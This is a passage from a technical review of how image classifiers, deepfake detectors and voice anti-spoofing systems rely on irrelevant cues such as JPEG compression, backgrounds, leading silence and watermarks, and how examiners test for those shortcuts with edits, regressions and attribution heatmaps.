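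Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found a way around this problem for detectors of AI-generated images. Like morph detectors, these look for faint traces of how an image was made. The researchers used GenImage, which combines the photographs of ImageNet with about as many images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly saved at a quality setting of 96 out of 100, while the generated images are in PNG format, which loses no detail. A detector could therefore do well in training by recognising JPEG compression. Grommelt and colleagues list six common datasets in which most of the real images have been JPEG-compressed and the generated ones are PNG files.

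They first compressed the generated test images, and the detectors missed many more of them, even at a quality setting of 95. The detectors may have associated compression with real photographs, or compression may have destroyed the traces of generation.

To separate these explanations, the researchers tested a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney on uncompressed photographs of real faces, which have no traces of generation to destroy. It classified 80.5% of them as real. After JPEG compression, that share rose to 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. This improvement is hard to explain unless the detector treats compression as evidence that a picture is real. Saving a generated image as a JPEG would then be enough to get it past such a detector.

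Image size was a second cue. The detectors resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on the original dimensions. Each generator produces images of one fixed size, while the real photographs vary in size. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more errors on real photographs close to the size of the generated images in their training data. The pattern was clear for several generators but absent for Stable Diffusion, whose images are about as large as most of the photographs. They used detectors trained on equally compressed images for this test, because the compression cue had made accuracy on real photographs almost perfect at every size, which would have hidden the effect.

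Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on real and generated images with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a newer design, although the training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Between generators that produce images of the same size, accuracy fell by about seven points. They think the earlier figure was too high because the shared size had helped the detectors.

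Matching the files doesn't remove every irrelevant cue. Some generators were trained on a different collection of photographs than the detectors, so a detector might still pick up the style of a collection. Later researchers designed tests with this in mind. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed real images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses one test set of only uncompressed images, and others in which the generated images follow descriptions of the real ones so that the content also matches.

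### When the edit causes the error

The main objection to all these experiments is that they test the model on pictures unlike any it will process in use. A model that never relied on the background may still misclassify a face on a black field or a fish with a jagged outline. This is a serious concern, because the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 13.9 points on same-class composites.

Using composites in both arms removes much of the problem, but the two arms are not equally unnatural. A fish cut out of one underwater picture fits fairly well into another. On a street, its colours and lighting look wrong and its edge stands out more, so some of the background gap may still come from the editing. But Xiao and colleagues note that composites can keep small traces of the original background. In a random composite, these traces still point to the right class, which would make the gap too small.

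An image can still contain information about its subject after the subject has been removed. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on subjects against black, so that it could learn nothing about backgrounds, and it still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly. They attribute this to the size of the cut-out rectangle, which gives a clue to what the subject was. Results on backgrounds alone should therefore be compared with those of such a network, as well as with the 11% expected from guessing.

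Inpainting, where a program fills the hole with invented scenery, produces more natural pictures. Xiao and colleagues avoided programs that learn to do this from data, since such a program might have learned that insects sit on flowers and put an insect back. Wang and Lu (2026) used one in *Inference Dynamics* to remove dogs from realistic synthetic images, but added checks. They generated three fillings for each image, ran an animal detector on all three, and kept the one with the weakest sign of an animal, unless that sign was still too strong. They also inspected 100 pairs by eye for every dataset and editing method, and revised the method if more than five failed. These checks catch a leftover dog, but they miss any cue that the detector isn't designed to find and the inspectors don't know to look for.

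Retraining is another way to answer the objection, because composites are familiar inputs to a model trained on them. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random composites, in which the background is unrelated to the class. On random composites in the test set, it was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs, and on backgrounds alone it scored about 15%, close to guessing. On the original photographs, however, it was less accurate than the other network. As with the retrained iris classifiers, its results don't show what the network trained on the originals was using. An assessor who has to judge a finished product can't replace it with a retrained one.

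The objection is stronger for detectors of manipulated images, such as morph detectors. A genuine photograph with a new background is a manipulated image, so a detector that rejects it may be working correctly. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm* includes images with replaced backgrounds among its manipulated examples. A laboratory testing such detectors would do better to photograph the same people in front of different walls. This costs more than editing files, but it leaves no seams, and laboratories that test for presentation attacks already need live people in front of a camera.

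### Cues that remain after removal inside the network

The preprint by Wang and Lu is subtitled *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*. Whether it undermines tests that mask part of an image depends on where the removal takes place.

A network processes an image in a sequence of layers, and each layer holds a set of numbers for every region of the picture. Wang and Lu ran a trained classifier twice, once on the original image and once on a copy with a different background. They then repeated the first run but stopped at a chosen layer. There they replaced the numbers for the background region with those from the second run and let the network finish. They did this separately for every layer and compared the scores for the class that the model had originally predicted:

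W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score with the edited image)

Suppose the original score is 8 and the edited image scores 5. If replacement at an early layer gives 5.2, W is 0.93, and the replacement has removed nearly all of the background's influence. If replacement at a later layer gives 7.6, W is 0.13, and nearly all of the influence remains. Wang and Lu call it lock-in when W stays at or below 0.20 for three layers in a row.

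The experiments used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and two datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the label. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of cases, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network, which is around the seventh of 12 blocks in the transformer. These percentages cover only cases where changing the cue in the image had clearly lowered the score, so they don't measure how often classifiers rely on backgrounds.

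This happens because layers combine information from different regions. By the middle of the network, the numbers for the bird's region also reflect the water around it, so replacing the numbers for the water's region is too late to remove the water's influence. The difference between the two runs had usually begun to spread beyond the background region before lock-in. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen and Gemma models, where information about the order of objects is spread across the parts of the network that represent the background.

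The transformer's design explains part of the result. A standard vision transformer computes its answer from a separate unit that belongs to no image region, and Wang and Lu never replaced that unit. Changing the image regions after the last block therefore can't affect the answer, so the depth at which such changes stop affecting it is more informative than the fact that they stop. Lock-in was nearly as common in ResNet-50, which has no such unit.

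Wang and Lu also checked whether the editing itself could produce the pattern. Neither swapping in another background of the same type nor replacing random regions of equal size reproduced it. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. When they chose the new backgrounds by a second method, the lock-in depths for 2,312 pairs correlated at 0.79 with those from the first method, and 60% differed by at most a tenth of the network's depth.

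This finding concerns interventions inside the network and doesn't count against swapping the background in the input image. The formula for W uses the model's output on the edited image as the standard for a cue-free result, and the original background never enters the network in that run. An examiner who blanked out the background region in a late layer and saw little change might conclude that the model ignores the background, when the background had already influenced the numbers elsewhere. A developer who tries to repair a model this way faces the same problem. Wang and Lu trained a module to reconstruct the background region's numbers as they would be without the cue. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 6 to 9 points higher at the module's best layer before lock-in than at its best layer afterwards.

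They score each correction by how far the model's output remains from its output on the edited image, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no improvement. Removing the cue from the input should score 0 by definition, but they report 0.36 for Waterbirds and 0.41 for UrbanCars, possibly because this comparison used different replacement backgrounds from the reference images. If so, the scores would reflect how much the output depends on which replacement the examiner chooses, as it did when Sahoo and colleagues exchanged scenes of the same type. An examiner can reduce this problem by pasting each subject onto several backgrounds of each type and averaging the results.

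## Experiments on silence and noise in voice biometrics

An examiner can alter a sound recording much as they would a photograph, for instance by cutting out the silence, adding noise or changing the file format while keeping the words and the label the same. Most of these experiments concern spoof detection, which means deciding whether the speech in a recording is human or machine-made. The machine may have read out a text (text-to-speech) or changed one person's recording to sound like another person (voice conversion). Researchers compare spoof detectors mainly on datasets from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The 2019 dataset has six kinds of fake in its training part and thirteen in its evaluation part, eleven of which are not in the training part.

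### The silence before the first word

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that the real recordings in this dataset had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. People pause before they speak and before they stop recording. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim these pauses from their training data because silences of arbitrary length make training harder, so the systems tend to start speaking at once.

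To measure how informative the cue is, Müller and colleagues trained a small network whose only input was the length of the leading silence in seconds. It reached up to 85% accuracy and an EER of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the same-photo detector for kinship, this result shows that the dataset contains a strong cue, but not that other detectors use it.

The researchers therefore trained three standard networks on four versions of the data. With whole recordings, the EERs were 5.9%, 7.5% and 8.3%. In the other versions, they trimmed the silence, took a random 2.4-second slice, or did both, and every EER was at least 19%. Without reliable access to the silence, all three networks did worse than the small network that used only the silence. The EER of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when it was trained on recordings without leading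 and trailing silence.

A further experiment is more informative because it involved no retraining. Müller and colleagues trained one of the networks on whole recordings and trimmed only the test recordings, and its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. Each EER has its own threshold, so a uniform shift in all the scores could not have caused the increase. Giving the networks the length of the silence as an extra input brought no improvement, presumably because the networks were already extracting it from the sound.

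### Length and content

Silence can also be legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues point out that recorded silence always contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator probably can't imitate perfectly. They objected only to the uneven length of the silences. A plausibility test for a spoof detector would have to treat the length of a silence differently from its content.

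In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated the share of each recording that is silent, which averages about 40% in real recordings. When they used this share as a score, the equal error rate (EER) was between 0.2% and 7.9% for the ten text-to-speech systems in the evaluation data. For the three voice conversion systems it was 46% to 47%, close to chance, because voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its pauses.

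They then compared detectors on recordings with different parts missing. Blanking the silence with zeros removes its content but keeps its length and position, while cutting it out removes those too. Blanking the speech leaves only the silence. The table gives EERs in percent for three detectors on the 2019 evaluation data, with the same treatment in training and testing.

| Detector | Whole recording | Silence blanked | Speech blanked | Silence cut out |
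|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 1.14 | 3.44 | 6.24 | 20.1 |
| LCNN | 6.76 | 4.66 | 18.5 | 26.4 |
| AASIST | 1.59 | 2.50 | 11.2 | 21.0 |

SENet had an EER of only 6.24% on audio with no speech. AASIST's EER rose by less than one percentage point when the silence was blanked but by almost 20 when it was removed, so AASIST seems to rely far more on the pattern of pauses than on what they contain. Part of the larger rise may come from the cuts themselves, which join pieces of speech that were never next to each other. The content of the pauses mattered most for voice conversion. With blanked silence, SENet's EER on one such system rose from 1.48% to 9.60%, but LCNN improved overall. Zhang and colleagues think LCNN had learned the silences of the training data too closely.

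Zhang and colleagues also added silence to the beginning and end of the fakes. Silence from real recordings raised AASIST's EER from 1.59% to 15.9% and SENet's from 1.14% to 23.1%. Silence from other fakes raised AASIST's to 10.1% but SENet's only to 2.65%. As in the same-class composites for images, both conditions contain an unnatural join. AASIST seems to react largely to the presence of extra silence, and SENet to whether the silence sounds real. The two kinds of silence may also have differed in length, which would make the comparison less clear.

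The strength of silence as a cue varies between datasets. In another dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a text-to-speech system whose recordings contained about as much silence as the human ones. A silence rule learned from ASVspoof would fail on those recordings even without an attacker.

### Planting a cue and modelling the score

Trimming tests a cue that somebody already suspects. *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that works with any disturbance an examiner can think of, or one identified by a program for naming audio cues. The examiner applies the disturbance to all recordings of one class, retrains the detector and tests it with the disturbance in the same class or in the other one. The method treats the detector as a black box, using only its scores.

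*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extended the method, using the 2019 dataset and five disturbances: MP3 compression, white noise, random changes in loudness, blanked non-speech, and μ-law coding, a coarse way of storing sound. The table shows EERs in percent for an older statistical detector (GMM) and for AASIST trained with RawBoost, a method that adds artificial distortions to the training recordings. In each cell, the first figure is for a cue planted in the real training recordings, and the second is for one planted in the fakes.

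| Disturbance | GMM, same class in testing | GMM, other class in testing | AASIST, same class in testing | AASIST, other class in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.99 / 97.85 | 0.88 / 0.52 | 35.96 / 36.03 |
| White noise | 0.00 / 0.01 | 99.98 / 99.99 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 99.82 / 99.95 |
| Loudness | 7.61 / 7.83 | 8.44 / 9.00 | 2.20 / 1.32 | 7.79 / 9.88 |
| Blanked non-speech | 2.40 / 0.57 | 81.67 / 90.53 | 1.33 / 0.56 | 1.90 / 27.06 |
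| μ-law coding | 0.41 / 0.38 | 78.79 / 82.02 | 1.98 / 1.62 | 2.26 / 1.64 |

Without disturbance, the EERs are 7.92% for the GMM and 1.59% for AASIST. An EER near 100% means that the detector rates nearly every fake as more likely to be real than nearly every real recording. A detector that merely lost the speech in the noise would have an EER near 50%, so both detectors had learned to classify recordings by the noise. The experiment shows which cues a type of detector will learn if the training data contain them, but it can't establish which cues a particular product has learned.

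An EER also doesn't show whether the scores of the real recordings fell or those of the fakes rose. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore fit a regression to the individual scores:

sᵢ = μ + d·yᵢ + β_real·Δᵢ,real + β_fake·Δᵢ,fake + bᵢ + εᵢ

Here sᵢ is the detector's score for test recording i, with higher scores for recordings that seem real. The label yᵢ is 1 for a real recording and 0 for a fake, μ is the average score of the fakes, and d is how much higher real recordings score when the disturbance has no effect. Δᵢ,real is 0 if the test recording had the same treatment as the real training recordings and 1 otherwise. Δᵢ,fake is the same comparison with the fake training recordings. The two β coefficients measure how much these differences change the score. The term bᵢ accounts for the speaker, whose recordings may all score a little high or low, and εᵢ is the remainder. In the experiments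 with planted cues, the researchers included the speaker effect in εᵢ.

If the real recordings are MP3-compressed in both training and testing, a real test recording matches the real training recordings in compression and differs from the fake ones, so its average score is μ + d + β_fake. A fake test recording scores μ + β_real on average. The gap between the classes is therefore d + β_fake − β_real. If the examiner compresses the fakes instead of the real recordings in the test, the gap becomes d + β_real − β_fake.

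Sahidullah and colleagues treat the coefficients as equal and opposite, with β_fake = β and β_real = −β, so the two gaps are d + 2β and d − 2β. For the GMM and MP3 compression, they estimated d at 0.287 and β at 0.513, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which makes the gaps 1.31 and −0.74. The negative gap means that fakes score higher than real recordings, consistent with the EERs near 100%. For loudness, β is only 0.002, and both gaps are close to 0.81.

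The equation gives the right direction but fits the details poorly. It assumes bell-shaped score distributions with equal spread, so a gap of 1.31 should leave an EER of about 20%, but the GMM's actual EER was zero. It also predicts the same gap whichever class had the cue in training, but for AASIST with blanked non-speech, the error rates in the two cases were 1.90% and 27.06%. An examiner would need to report the error rates alongside the coefficients.

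The same regression can be used on unaltered recordings. Sahidullah and colleagues measured the share of non-speech in each recording and calculated how much more typical it was of the real training recordings than of the fake ones. They used this number in place of the Δ terms and allowed for the kind of fake as well as the speaker. For real recordings, the coefficient was 3.78 with the GMM and 3.89 with AASIST, so those with a share of non-speech more typical of real speech scored higher. The coefficients for the estimated noise level were all between −0.38 and 0.07, so non-speech is much more closely related to the scores. The evidence for a shortcut is mixed, however, because the non-speech coefficients for fakes were negative, at −2.67 and −1.49. A detector that simply took long pauses as a sign of real speech should give higher scores to fakes with realistic pauses.

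Sahidullah and colleagues tested speaker verification without planting a cue. They used a standard model to compare pairs of clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices from YouTube. Some same-speaker pairs came from a single YouTube recording, so they shared a room and a microphone. When the impostors had the speaker's gender and country, the equal error rate (EER) was 0.39% with these pairs and 2.63% with same-speaker pairs from different recordings. When the impostors had a different gender and country, the EERs were 0.11% and 0.69%, respectively.

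The regression for this task replaces the Δ terms with three yes-or-no variables: whether the two recordings share a source recording, the speakers' gender, and their country. Having the same speaker raised the similarity score by 0.534, and sharing a source recording added 0.171, about a third as much. Gender added 0.009 and country 0.011. The model may have used the room and microphone, but a person's voice also changes less within one conversation than over a year. The regression can't separate these explanations, because the comparisons included no pairs of different speakers from the same recording. It does show that a laboratory's choice of pairs can make a verification system look several times better.

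### Telling a shortcut from a change in conditions

Noise can affect real and fake recordings differently even when nobody has planted a cue. *Beyond Silence* (Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2024) tested AASIST after ordinary training and found an EER of 0.83%. Adding white noise to the real test recordings raised the EER to 31.08%, while adding it to the fakes lowered the EER to 0.39%. The detector may have learned to treat noise as a sign of a fake. But it may also flag any recording unlike the clean real speech in its training data, or the noise may hide the features it needs to recognize real speech.

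Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, address this ambiguity with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph starts with the mechanism M that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a machine. M determines the true label S and leaves two kinds of trace in the recording:

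- Z, the intrinsic traces of synthesis, such as errors in the phase of the sound waves. These are the evidence a detector should use.
- C_d, the side effects of a particular production process, such as short pauses or a fixed peak volume. A different process could have avoided them.

A third influence, C_i, covers telephone lines, file compression and other conditions that affect both real and fake speech. Z, C_d and C_i shape the recording x. The detector turns x into an internal representation Ẑ, which it uses to produce its answer. In an ideal detector, given Z, Ẑ is independent of C_d and C_i.

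Rubio and colleagues diagnose a shortcut only if two conditions hold together:

1. C_d and S are statistically related in the training data.
2. Ẑ still depends on C_d when Z is held fixed.

Ordinary sensitivity, such as failing on a noisy telephone line that has nothing to do with the label, doesn't meet these conditions.

An assessor can check the first condition without the detector. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of every recording and calculated how far each property's distribution differed between real and fake speech. Properties of the non-speech parts separated real from fake speech strongly in both the training and evaluation data of ASVspoof 2019, less well in the 2021 evaluation data, and hardly at all in ASVspoof 5, the latest edition, whose organisers trimmed the evaluation recordings.

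For the second condition, they changed the evaluation recordings in thirteen ways, either in the fakes only or in both classes.

| What changes | Changes |
|---|---|
| Non-speech (4) | Four seconds of digital silence or white noise, at the start or the end |
| Frequencies (4) | Removal of 0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz; a lower sampling rate of 8 kHz |
| Energy (5) | White noise at three strengths; two different peak volumes |

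They measure the result by detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, instead of the EER. They choose the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the unaltered evaluation data and keep it fixed. The relative change in cost is

δ = (cost after the change − cost before) / cost before

All the detectors combine a large pre-trained speech model, XLS-R, with a smaller classifier. Two are enough to show the main result. Both were trained on the 2019 data, and XLS-R was fine-tuned in both. One was trained on recordings altered with RawBoost, and the other on recordings put through a longer series of alterations that included trimming non-speech.

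When the researchers added four seconds of digital silence to the start of the fakes, δ was 63.73 for the RawBoost detector and 0.49 for the one trained with trimming. When they added silence to the end, δ was 43.73 and 0.39. But when the recordings had passed through telephone and internet codecs, both detectors got worse by about the same amount, with δ at 0.81 and 0.68. Rubio and colleagues treat an equal loss as a sign of changed conditions, and a loss only in detectors that could have learned the cue as a sign of a shortcut.

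This reasoning assumes that non-speech contains hardly any traces of synthesis. Removing all frequencies below 2 kHz from both classes also produced a large δ, 32.99 for the RawBoost detector and 8.03 for the other, but the researchers don't call this a shortcut, because those frequencies contain most of the evidence in the speech itself. Müller and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disagree with the assumption about non-speech, at least for the content of recorded pauses. Adding silence avoids part of the problem because it keeps the original pauses, but only if the added silence doesn't displace anything.

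### When the relative figure misleads

A δ of 63.73 is less alarming than it sounds because the starting cost is very small. The next table shows the costs calculated from the published figures for silence at the start of the fakes.

| Detector and test data | Cost before | δ | Cost after | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, 2019 | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Trained with trimming, 2019 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
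| RawBoost, 2021 | 0.302 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Trained with trimming, 2021 | 0.442 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On the 2019 data with added silence, the RawBoost detector has a lower cost than the detector trained with trimming (0.26 against 0.30), although its relative figure looks bad. Rounding can't reverse this order, because even a starting cost of 0.0045 would lead to a cost of only 0.29 after silence is added. If these were the only figures available, a buyer who expects attackers to add silence would have reason to prefer the RawBoost detector, despite its more obvious shortcut.

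The relative figure, δ, also exaggerates the difference between the datasets. The RawBoost detector's δ falls from 63.73 on the 2019 data to 0.57 on the 2021 data, and Rubio and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between silence and label. But the absolute increase in cost shrinks only from 0.25 to 0.17. Much of the drop in δ comes from dividing by a larger starting cost. The researchers warn that a near-zero starting cost can inflate δ, and they advise reporting absolute costs when comparing models.

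In a feature check, a large δ, or a large absolute rise, is evidence that the detector depends on silence. The cost afterwards measures how well the detector performs when somebody manipulates the silence. A detector can depend little on silence and still perform worse at the task than one that depends on it more.

The four seconds of added silence may also have left the detectors almost no speech to judge. The detectors accept a fixed input of 64,600 samples, or 4.04 seconds at 16,000 samples a second, and four seconds of silence take up 64,000 of those samples. If the researchers added the silence and then kept only the first 64,600 samples, 600 samples of the original recording would remain, less than four hundredths of a second. A rise in cost would then not be evidence of a shortcut. Rubio and colleagues don't say whether they cut the padded test recordings this way.

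Two of their results suggest that lost speech isn't the whole explanation. If the cut removes the end of the recording, silence at the end should leave the beginning intact, yet the RawBoost detector's δ was still 43.73. When both classes had four seconds of silence at the start, the cost of the detector trained with trimming fell by 11%, which would be very unlikely if it had received almost no speech. However, that detector's training adjusted the length differently, so its result isn't conclusive for the RawBoost detector. A shorter silence or a longer input would have avoided this uncertainty.

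### What trimming silence costs

Trimming the silence from all recordings is the simplest fix if its length is an irrelevant cue, but the error rates then rise sharply. *Beyond Silence* reports the effect of trimming for AASIST-L, a smaller version of AASIST. The EER was 1.39% without trimming, 25.14% when Shim and colleagues trimmed only the test recordings, 35.05% when they trimmed only the training recordings, and 18.65% when they trimmed both. RawBoost didn't help, as the EER with both trimmed was 19.73%.

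The difference between 25.14% and 18.65% shows how much a mismatch between training and testing can add. An assessor who trims the test recordings of a finished product will measure this mismatch together with the loss of the cue. Part of the remaining 17 points, between 1.39% and 18.65%, is accuracy that existed only because the fakes in the dataset had unnatural pauses, and a detector would lose it against fakes with natural ones. Another part may come from breathing and background noise in the pauses, which are legitimate evidence. No experiment here measures the two parts separately.

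The result also depends on the trimming tool. Zhang and colleagues used a program that classifies short windows of a recording as speech or silence, and longer windows left more of the silence in place. With windows of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds, SENet's EER was 20.1%, 14.1% and 8.7%. Two laboratories that define silence differently could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same detector.

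Rubio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the drawback of trimming. On the unaltered 2019 data, the detector trained with trimming had a cost of 0.203, about fifty times that of the RawBoost detector. Its cost was also higher on the 2021 data. Its training also included added echoes, noise and simulated codecs, so trimming alone may not explain the higher costs.

The challenge organisers have changed their tests. The 2021 challenge included hidden evaluation sets without the non-speech parts, and *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming* (2026) reports that the top systems did worse on them, particularly against text-to-speech. ASVspoof 5 has trimmed evaluation data, but its training part still has the uneven pauses. When Rubio and colleagues added that training part to the 2019 training data, the link between non-speech and label became stronger. A RawBoost detector trained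 on both sets still had a δ of 15.60 for leading silence on the 2019 evaluation data, so adding data from sources with the same bias had not removed the shortcut.

### Watermarks that mark real voices as fake

The uneven silences were accidental, but makers of speech generators now deliberately add watermarks, which are inaudible signals that let software recognise synthetic speech. If a detector wasn't trained on watermarked speech, any effect of the watermark reflects ordinary sensitivity to an unfamiliar signal. *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (2025) reports that EERs rose as the share of watermarked test recordings increased. If the fakes in the training data have watermarks and the real recordings don't, a detector could instead learn to identify fakes by their watermarks.

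In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two AASIST detectors on the same recordings from the 2019 ASVspoof data, except that all of one detector's training fakes had the PerTh watermark. They trimmed the leading and trailing silence to exclude the older shortcut, which is why the error rates are higher than usual. The table gives EERs in percent.

| Test recordings with a watermark | Detector trained without watermarks | Detector trained with watermarked fakes |
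|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| None | 13.8 | 31.2 |
| Real recordings only | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| Both | 12.9 | 17.4 |

The second detector looks excellent when the fakes have watermarks, as they would in a test set from the same source. When only the real recordings have them, its EER is 75%, compared with 16% for the first detector on the same recordings. At a fixed threshold, it classified 58% of the watermarked real recordings as fake, compared with 0.3% for the first detector. It also missed 80% of the fakes without watermarks, while the first detector missed 37%. The second detector tends to classify recordings with watermarks as fake and recordings without them as real, which is strong evidence that it uses the watermark as a shortcut. Two other detector designs showed the same pattern.

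The last row of the table shows another weakness of the EER. With watermarks on both classes, the second detector classified 58% of the real recordings as fake at the fixed threshold, although its EER was only 17.4%. The EER is calculated with a new threshold for every test set, but a detector in use has to keep the one its operator has chosen.

Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector through its public interface, using 100 real English recordings for each watermark. PerTh raised the average score for being fake from 7.8% to 19.3%, and the share of real recordings wrongly classified as fake from 4% to 13%. The latter increase was only nine recordings, and the increases for two other watermarks were even smaller. A fourth watermark, which the researchers had no reason to think was in the training data, caused no increase. The vendor confirmed that its training data had contained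 large amounts of speech with PerTh, which makes it more likely that the detector had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of synthesis. It still caught nearly all fakes without a watermark, so it had evidently learned other signs as well. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, the company that makes PerTh.

Repairing this fault, unlike trimming silence, barely reduced accuracy. Müller and Debus retrained the detector on the original recordings plus a watermarked copy of each, both real and fake. On recordings without watermarks, its EER was 14.4%, compared with 13.8% for the detector trained without watermarks. After retraining, adding a watermark to real speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

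Whether a detector should ignore the watermark depends on who might tamper with it. If nobody has a reason to cheat, a watermark is good evidence that speech is synthetic. But an attacker can remove it from a fake or add it to a real recording to discredit the speaker. Müller and Debus therefore recommend that the detector ignore the watermark and that a separate check look for it.

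## Heatmaps and the share of a decision that lies outside the face

To test a classifier by swapping a wall or trimming a silence, an examiner has to suspect already that the wall or silence matters. Attribution methods score every part of an input, so a high score can appear where nobody expected it, as it did on the copyright tag in the horse photographs. For photographs of people, the share of relevance that falls on the face also summarizes the heatmap in a number that could go into a test report.

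### Three ways to score pixels

In a 2021 white paper, Berghoff and colleagues sorted methods for explaining single decisions into those that alter the input, those that fit a simpler model to the classifier, and those that use the network's internal structure.

In occlusion, the examiner covers one patch of the picture, runs the classifier again and records how far the score drops. This drop is the patch's attribution. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16, so one heatmap takes 197 runs, including one on the unaltered picture. The examiner needs only the network's score, not access to its interior. If a product returns only "accept" or "reject", occlusion can reveal only the patches that flip the decision when covered. Berghoff and colleagues warn that the results are highly sensitive to the kind of alteration.

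LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simpler model. It divides the picture into segments, hides random selections of them, and records the classifier's score each time. It then looks for the weights that best reproduce these scores in a linear formula:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first segment is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and w₁ is that segment's attribution. LIME needs the same access as occlusion but usually many more runs. The weights also depend on which selections the program happened to draw.

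Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmaps, uses the internal structure. The examiner needs the network's weights and the activation of every unit, which a manufacturer may not want to hand over. In return, one run forwards and one pass backwards are enough. LRP treats the output score as relevance and passes it back layer by layer. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ·wₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

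where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j has already received. Each unit gets a part of Rⱼ in proportion to its contribution to unit j. Programs usually add a small number to the denominator so that it can't come too close to zero.

Suppose the output unit of a tiny live-face detector has two inputs. The face input has an activation of 2 and a weight of 3, and the wall input has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 6 and 2, so the score for "live" is 8, and the rule gives the face a relevance of 6 and the wall a relevance of 2. If the wall's weight were −0.5, the contributions would be 6 and −2 and the score would be 4. The face would receive 6/4 · 4 = 6 and the wall −2/4 · 4 = −2, so the wall would count against "live".

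Researchers often use other rules in some layers. A common one for image networks handles positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive part by 2 and the negative part by −1. With the negative wall weight, this rule assigns 8 to the face and −4 to the wall. The sum is still 4, but the wall's relevance has doubled without any change to the detector.

Berghoff and colleagues report that methods that use a model's internal structure need much less computation and score better on a range of criteria. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the white paper, also co-invented LRP.

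### Turning a heatmap into a number

To calculate the relevance share, the examiner marks a region of the picture, called the mask, and divides:

relevance share = attribution inside the mask / total attribution

For the tiny detector with the positive wall weight, the face has a share of 6/8, or 75%, and 25% of the attribution lies outside the face. On a real heatmap, the answer depends on where the mask ends and what the examiner does with negative values. Take an invented heatmap with these sums:

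| Region | Part of the picture's area | Positive attribution | Negative attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner face | 30% | 60 | −10 |
| Hair, ears and outline of the head | 15% | 20 | −5 |
| Background | 55% | 20 | −25 |

The same heatmap gives six different relevance shares:

| Negative values | Mask covers the inner face | Mask covers the whole head |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 60% | 80% |
| Counted as positive | 50% | 68% |
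| Kept as negative | 83% | 108% |

A share of 108% is possible because the background's total is −5. Keeping the signs also lets positive and negative scores in the background cancel out, so a background that strongly affects the decision can appear unimportant. Dropping the negative values can also hide the background's influence, because a wall that counts against "live" counts towards "fake", and the detector is using it either way. Taking absolute values seems the best way to measure how much the model uses the background, although it also adds up any random speckle in the heatmap.

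The larger mask raises the share partly because it covers more of the picture, so a relevance share is hard to interpret without the mask's area. If the attribution were spread evenly, the inner face would have a share of 30% and the whole head 45%. With negative values dropped, the actual share is 2.0 times as large for the inner face and 1.8 times as large for the whole head.

Occlusion results also depend on the reference, which is whatever replaces the covered part. In the tiny detector, a black reference might set both inputs to 0. Covering the face then lowers the score by 6 and covering the wall lowers it by 2, for a face share of 75%. A grey reference that sets both inputs to 1 gives drops of 3 and 1.5, for a share of 67%. If the reference is a photograph of another person in front of the same wall, the inputs might be 1 and 4. This gives drops of 3 and 0, for a share of 100%. The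 wall still contributes a quarter of the score, but occlusion can't detect this contribution when the replacement wall is identical.

### A morph detector whose heatmap points to the wrong eye

Seibold, Samek and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate and Robust Neural Networks for Security Related Applications*, used relevance shares to examine morph detectors. They collected about 1,900 passport-style photographs of different people and blended same-gender pairs into morphs. The detectors were VGG19 networks, pre-trained on ImageNet, that received only the area between the eyebrows and the mouth.

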